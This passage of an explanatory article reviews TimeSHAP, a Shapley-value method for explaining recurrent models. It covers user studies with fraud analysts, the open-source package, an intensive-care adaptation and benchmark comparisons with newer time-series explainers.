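| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
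| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

The last two columns come from the second study, and its times include a ten-minute penalty whenever an analyst passed a case on. This time, the score helped analysts decide almost half a minute faster and more accurately. They mainly avoided blocking honest customers and caught no more fraud, so the revenue lost hardly changed. Adding an explanation slowed them down again and did not significantly improve any measure of correctness. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations.

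The analysts nevertheless felt better informed with explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with a real explanation. They noticed something wrong with the placebo explanations and rated the information much lower, but their decisions were no worse.

Three analysts is a very small sample, even though they were the retailer's entire staff for this work. They saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by then. Unlike at work, they got no feedback on their mistakes, so the study can't show whether analysts learn to use explanations over time.

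The interviews afterwards give some idea of what went wrong. One analyst stopped using the explanations when they made no sense, and worked faster as a result. Another checked each one against the data, which took time. All the analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify, and one suggested putting the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling.

Feedzai's researchers then asked whether simulated users could stand in for scarce analysts. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies* reports that in the simulations, all the explainers performed equally well and none beat the baseline without explanations. This matches the analyst study, but the researchers used the analysts' results to judge whether the simulation worked, so the match is more a check on the simulation than new evidence about people.

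The largest of Feedzai's studies, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), tests Shapley values specifically. It compares eight ways of filling in removed inputs. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews on five datasets covering fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Each participant saw some cases without an explanation and others with the four largest attributions, always in the same layout, so that only the type of Shapley value varied. The code and data are released as "SHAP Value Function Evaluation".

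None of the eight reliably improved accuracy. One of them, which replaces removed inputs with their averages as TimeSHAP does, multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.05 (standard error 0.21), so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. It also multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.49, a clear increase. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard this combination as a warning of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without deciding any better. How far the model's score was from the truth mattered much more to accuracy than the type of explanation did.

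The study also found that the usual technical measures for judging explanations, including a deletion test, did not predict which explanations people would find clear or would give them confidence. Participants had less confidence when explanations concentrated the credit on a few features, although many researchers assume such explanations are easier to understand. They found explanations clearest when the method drew a replacement for each removed value independently from the data, which produces some of the least realistic inputs.

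TimeSHAP might do better than the explanations in these studies, none of which explained a recurrent model. They listed features of a single case, and an experienced analyst can take in much of that at a glance. A history of 138 events is harder to scan, so an explanation that points to one enrollment and the login after it might save time that a list of features does not. Feedzai could test this with the same design by giving analysts the model's score and the full history, with TimeSHAP's event attributions in one condition and randomly highlighted events in another.

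## How has TimeSHAP been used, extended and tested since its release?

Feedzai's GitHub repository for TimeSHAP dates from 10 January 2022, the year after the KDD paper. Other researchers have since adapted TimeSHAP to intensive care and tested it against newer methods.

### The software package

The user gives the package one or more sequences to explain, a background event, and a function that runs the model. The function receives a batch of altered sequences and returns one score for each. Since the package needs nothing else from the model, it works with PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries for building neural networks.

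The function can also return the model's hidden state, which Bento and colleagues say has "a very high impact" on speed. In their PyTorch example, the function also accepts a hidden state, so a program can start from the saved states of the old block. In the earlier illustration, pruning groups 53 of the 60 events. Scoring all 256 coalitions from the beginning requires processing 15,360 events, while starting from the saved states reduces the total to 1,898, about an eighth.

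For a single sequence, the local report plots the pruning curve and the attributions of events, features and cells. The global report repeats the event and feature explanations for many sequences and combines them in two plots. Another function tabulates how much different tolerances would shorten the sequences, so users can choose one before running the slower calculations. Global event plots can show that the latest event matters most on average, but they need careful interpretation because the third-last event may be a login in one history and a payment in another.

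Outsiders can't rerun the bank-fraud study, but the tutorial uses a public dataset, AReM, which contains body-sensor recordings of activities such as cycling. One notebook prepares the data, trains a recurrent model in PyTorch and explains it at every level, and a second does the same with a TensorFlow model.

Maintenance has been uneven. In spring 2025, ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, listed 50 commits by five people, with the last code update on 21 December 2023. Feedzai later resumed work and released version 1.0.5, which supports Python 3.10 to 3.14, on 20 November 2026. The project now has a changelog and a contributor guide, neither of which appeared in the 2025 listing.

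By 1 December 2026, the download counter pepy.tech had recorded 49,160 downloads of TimeSHAP, including 1,696 in the previous 30 days. These figures include downloads by automated systems that reinstall a package whenever they test other software, so the number of users is probably much smaller. In spring 2025, the repository had 171 stars, which are little more than bookmarks, and 32 forks, which are copies of the code. Neither count shows whether a bank or hospital relies on the explanations.

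A search for uses of TimeSHAP can also turn up other methods with the same name. Vikas Raykar's documentation describes one that explains forecasts of a single time series with the help of tree-based models. Another package includes one that is closer to Feedzai's, but according to its documentation, *Source code for shap_enhanced.explainers.TimeSHAP*, it roughly estimates importance and keeps only the highest-ranked events, wherever they fall in the sequence. Feedzai's pruning keeps an unbroken run of recent events and still gives the older ones a joint attribution.

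### Explaining a prediction at every time step

A fraud model gives one score to the latest event, whereas a hospital model may update its estimate throughout a patient's stay. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition*, Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) adapted TimeSHAP to models that update their estimates in this way, naming the new method IT-SHAP (Irregular Time Shapley Additive Explanations).

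Their GRU estimates the risk that an intensive-care patient has or will acquire bacteria that resist several antibiotics. It uses records from the University Hospital of Fuenlabrada in Madrid and makes a new prediction at every time step. Averaged over time, its AUC was 0.78, meaning it ranked a patient with resistant bacteria above one without them about 78% of the time. IT-SHAP estimates how relevant each feature is to each prediction.

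The explanations highlighted earlier cultures without resistant bacteria, certain patterns of antibiotic use and conditions in the ward. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues suggest that early detection could help doctors decide whom to isolate as a precaution. The explanations alone can't justify a change in treatment, though. An antibiotic might raise the model's estimate because it encourages resistance, or because doctors give it to patients who are already ill and at higher risk anyway.

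Ho and colleagues had also explained repeated predictions in intensive care, but they kept the hidden state fixed and so could attribute a prediction only to inputs from the current hour. TimeSHAP can also attribute it to inputs from earlier days, but its attributions are harder to compare between days because the base score changes with the length of the history. An antibiotic's attribution can therefore differ between day three and day ten even if the model treats the drug the same way.

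Hospital records also contain gaps, because not everything is measured at every time step. The Fuenlabrada model sets missing values to zero. TimeSHAP usually replaces a removed value with an average, which would be a poor substitute for a missing one because it would represent a typical measurement where the hospital made none. Anyone applying the method to irregular records has to decide whether "removing" a test means giving it an average result or treating it as not done.

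### Other ways to divide a sequence

Most of TimeSHAP's successors keep Shapley values but change which inputs receive them. Suppose a monitor records a patient's vital signs every minute, and a model raises its risk score by 0.60 because heart rate rises while blood pressure falls over the same half hour. TimeSHAP's event explanation might split that increase into 30 attributions of about 0.02, one for each minute. All would fall below the relevance threshold of 0.1 that Bento and colleagues used, so the cell-level explanation would not single out any of those minutes, even though together they account for the increase.

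Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, describe several ways of using larger units:

- WindowSHAP gives credit to fixed windows of neighbouring time steps.
- TSHAP uses windows that slide along the series. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, developed it partly because ordinary SHAP is so expensive for long series that researchers usually settle for approximations.
- SequenceSHAP divides the series into longer subsequences, with the same boundaries for every variable.
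- ShaTS uses groups that an expert defines in advance, such as all the sensors on one machine.
- GroupSegment-SHAP, Kim and Park's own method, finds groups of related variables in the data and divides time separately for each group.

GroupSegment-SHAP measures how strongly the variables in each pair depend on each other in the training data, and clusters the variables accordingly. Within each group, it finds the point where the values before and after differ most. If the difference is statistically significant, it splits the series there and searches each part again. Each combination of a variable group and a time segment then counts as one input. In the hospital example, heart rate and blood pressure would ideally form one group and the half hour one segment, so a single input would receive the whole 0.60.

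GroupSegment-SHAP reduces the number of inputs from 12,000 cells to about 32 blocks for ten-second heart recordings with 12 channels and 1,000 time steps. Grouping the variables seems to matter more than finding the right moments to split. In a deletion test on electrical-transformer data, the full method scored 25.9. The score fell to 23.3 with fixed time windows and to 18.2 with ungrouped variables.

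Long segments are less suitable for bank histories than for sensor data. Kim and Park set a minimum segment length of 4 to 100 time steps, depending on the dataset, which makes sense for sensors because one reading alone seldom means much. In an account takeover, a single password change may be the most important event. One attribution for a segment containing that change and three ordinary payments would be less useful to an analyst than TimeSHAP's separate attributions.

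### How it compares with newer methods

Kim and Park compared six methods on four datasets, using a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent model that reads each sequence forwards and backwards. The tasks were to recognise activities from smartphone sensors (HAR), forecast the load on an electrical transformer (ETTm1), identify abnormal heart recordings (PTB-XL) and predict the next day's return on the S&P 500.

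Their deletion test replaced cells with averages, a few at a time. A higher score means the explanation identified cells the model relied on more. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | HAR | ETTm1 | PTB-XL | S&P 500 (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.523 | 10.3 | 0.066 | 1.18 |
| WindowSHAP | 1.912 | 17.3 | 0.087 | 1.62 |
| TimeSHAP | 2.294 | 14.9 | 0.098 | 2.41 |
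| TSHAP | 3.089 | 24.4 | 0.087 | 3.24 |
| SequenceSHAP | 3.453 | 22.2 | 0.132 | 3.70 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | 3.955 | 26.5 | 0.171 | 5.94 |

TimeSHAP beat KernelSHAP but lost to SequenceSHAP and GroupSegment-SHAP on every dataset. The same was true when Kim and Park replaced the LSTM with a transformer and with Mamba, two other types of sequence model, so the result is unlikely to be specific to the LSTM.

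The win over KernelSHAP is less impressive than it looks. Kim and Park gave all the methods the same nominal number of samples, but KernelSHAP had to estimate a separate attribution for every cell, from 220 cells in the stock data to 12,000 in the heart recordings. Estimating thousands of attributions from a small sample gives very noisy results.

TimeSHAP had a handicap of its own, because Kim and Park divided each of its event attributions equally among the features at that time step. The stock data has 11 variables per day. If only one of them mattered on a given day, the test would still have treated all 11 as equally important and deleted the ten irrelevant values along with the relevant one. TimeSHAP can produce attributions for single cells, but the comparison didn't use them. The result is fair evidence that event attributions are a poor guide to individual cells, but it doesn't show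 how well TimeSHAP identifies important events.

Kim and Park ran a second test on synthetic data, where the correct answer was known to be a block of related variables over one stretch of time. They measured the overlap between the true cells and those each method ranked highest, where 1 is a perfect match. TimeSHAP averaged 0.081, KernelSHAP 0.080, SequenceSHAP 0.324 and GroupSegment-SHAP 0.403. They acknowledge that the design may favour their own method, since the hidden patterns have exactly the shape it looks for.

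Event attributions could not have scored well here because they don't distinguish between variables. The data had 12 variables in four groups and 100 time steps in five segments. If the groups and segments were equal in size, one true block covered three variables over 20 time steps. An event attribution that found exactly the right time steps would have had an overlap of 0.14 to 0.25, depending on how many cells the test selected. TimeSHAP's score was lower, so it probably missed many of the right time steps too.

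TimeSHAP was also the slowest method on every dataset except HAR, where SequenceSHAP was slower. At the largest sampling budget, TimeSHAP took 2.0 seconds per transformer forecast, compared with 0.47 for GroupSegment-SHAP, and 29.7 seconds for heart recordings, compared with 2.4. The comparison covered four datasets.

Kim and Park don't report whether they used TimeSHAP's pruning, but the timings suggest they didn't. On the transformer data, the running time rose almost exactly in proportion to the budget, from 0.40 seconds at a budget of 10 to 2.00 seconds at 50. A pruning search takes the same time whatever the budget, so it should have added a fixed amount to each figure unless it stopped almost immediately. Without pruning, TimeSHAP is slower and its estimates are less stable.

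The bidirectional model would have weakened the speed advantage of pruning anyway. Its backward half reads the most recent events first, so changing any of them alters its response to the old block, and a program can't compute that response once and reuse it. Feedzai's GRU reads only forwards, so these timings are a poor guide to how long TimeSHAP would take on a fraud model like it.

### Forecasts and transformers

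In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) tested TimeSHAP on MOMENT, a general-purpose forecasting model that isn't recurrent. MOMENT read 512 past values and predicted the next 72, and each explanation ranked the 128 most recent values. The researchers then replaced the highest-ranked values with the dataset's average. A forecast step passed if it changed by at least a minimum amount and by clearly more than when they replaced random or low-ranked values instead.

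The four datasets cover an electrical transformer (ETTh1), exchange rates, flu-like illness (ILI) and weather. The table gives the percentage of forecast steps that passed:

| Method | ETTh1 | Exchange | ILI | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| NVExplain, semantic flow | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |
| NVExplain, full version | 96.8 | 59.9 | 50.6 | 72.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
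| Attention weights | 21.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 |
| Random ranking | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |

Semantic flow, the simpler version of NVExplain, measures how much the model's internal representation changes as the input window moves forward. It matched TimeSHAP on the transformer data and beat it on the other three datasets. The full version, which adds a simple surrogate model to make the explanation easier to read, beat TimeSHAP on only two of the four. Integrated gradients, which add up the model's gradients between a background input and the real one, did better than TimeSHAP on two datasets and worse on two.

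In the reported timings, TimeSHAP took between 20 and 159 seconds per dataset, while semantic flow took between 2 and 15 seconds. Integrated gradients were slower than both. But semantic flow needs access to the model's internal representation, so a user who can only query the model cannot use it.

Li and colleagues call their results preliminary and don't mention pruning. Their pass rates are hard to apply to fraud detection, because past temperatures and exchange rates are earlier values of the quantity the model predicts, while a login or a new password has no such direct link to a fraud score. TimeSHAP's results also ranged from 99.1% to 44.4% with the same forecasting model, so a good result on one dataset doesn't show that the method will work well on another.

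Another way to speed up explanations is to train a model to produce its own. In *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining*, Cheng, Xing and colleagues (2025) built ShapTST, a transformer that outputs both a prediction and its attributions. During training, they repeatedly hid parts of each sequence so that the model learned to estimate how much the missing parts contributed. Once trained, it can produce both outputs in a single run.

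On four datasets, including the AReM data from Feedzai's tutorial, ShapTST produced explanations 3.5 to 4.7 times faster than TimeSHAP did for an ordinary transformer, which Cheng and colleagues round to "4-5X". The explanations were nearly equal in quality, measured by how well attributions match the effect of removing inputs. On AReM, ShapTST scored 0.688 and TimeSHAP 0.650. The differences on the other three datasets were below 0.01, and two of them favoured TimeSHAP.

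The speed gain is surprisingly small for a method that replaces thousands of model runs with one. Cheng and colleagues may have given TimeSHAP far fewer than the 32,000 coalitions used in the fraud study, but they report neither the number nor whether they used pruning. Their times also leave out ShapTST's extra training, which is worthwhile only if users need many explanations. Like attention, ShapTST can't explain a recurrent model that a bank already uses.

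All three comparisons come from researchers presenting competing methods, who chose the datasets and TimeSHAP's settings. Their measurements may still be accurate, but none tested TimeSHAP on long, irregular histories of separate events like those it was built for.
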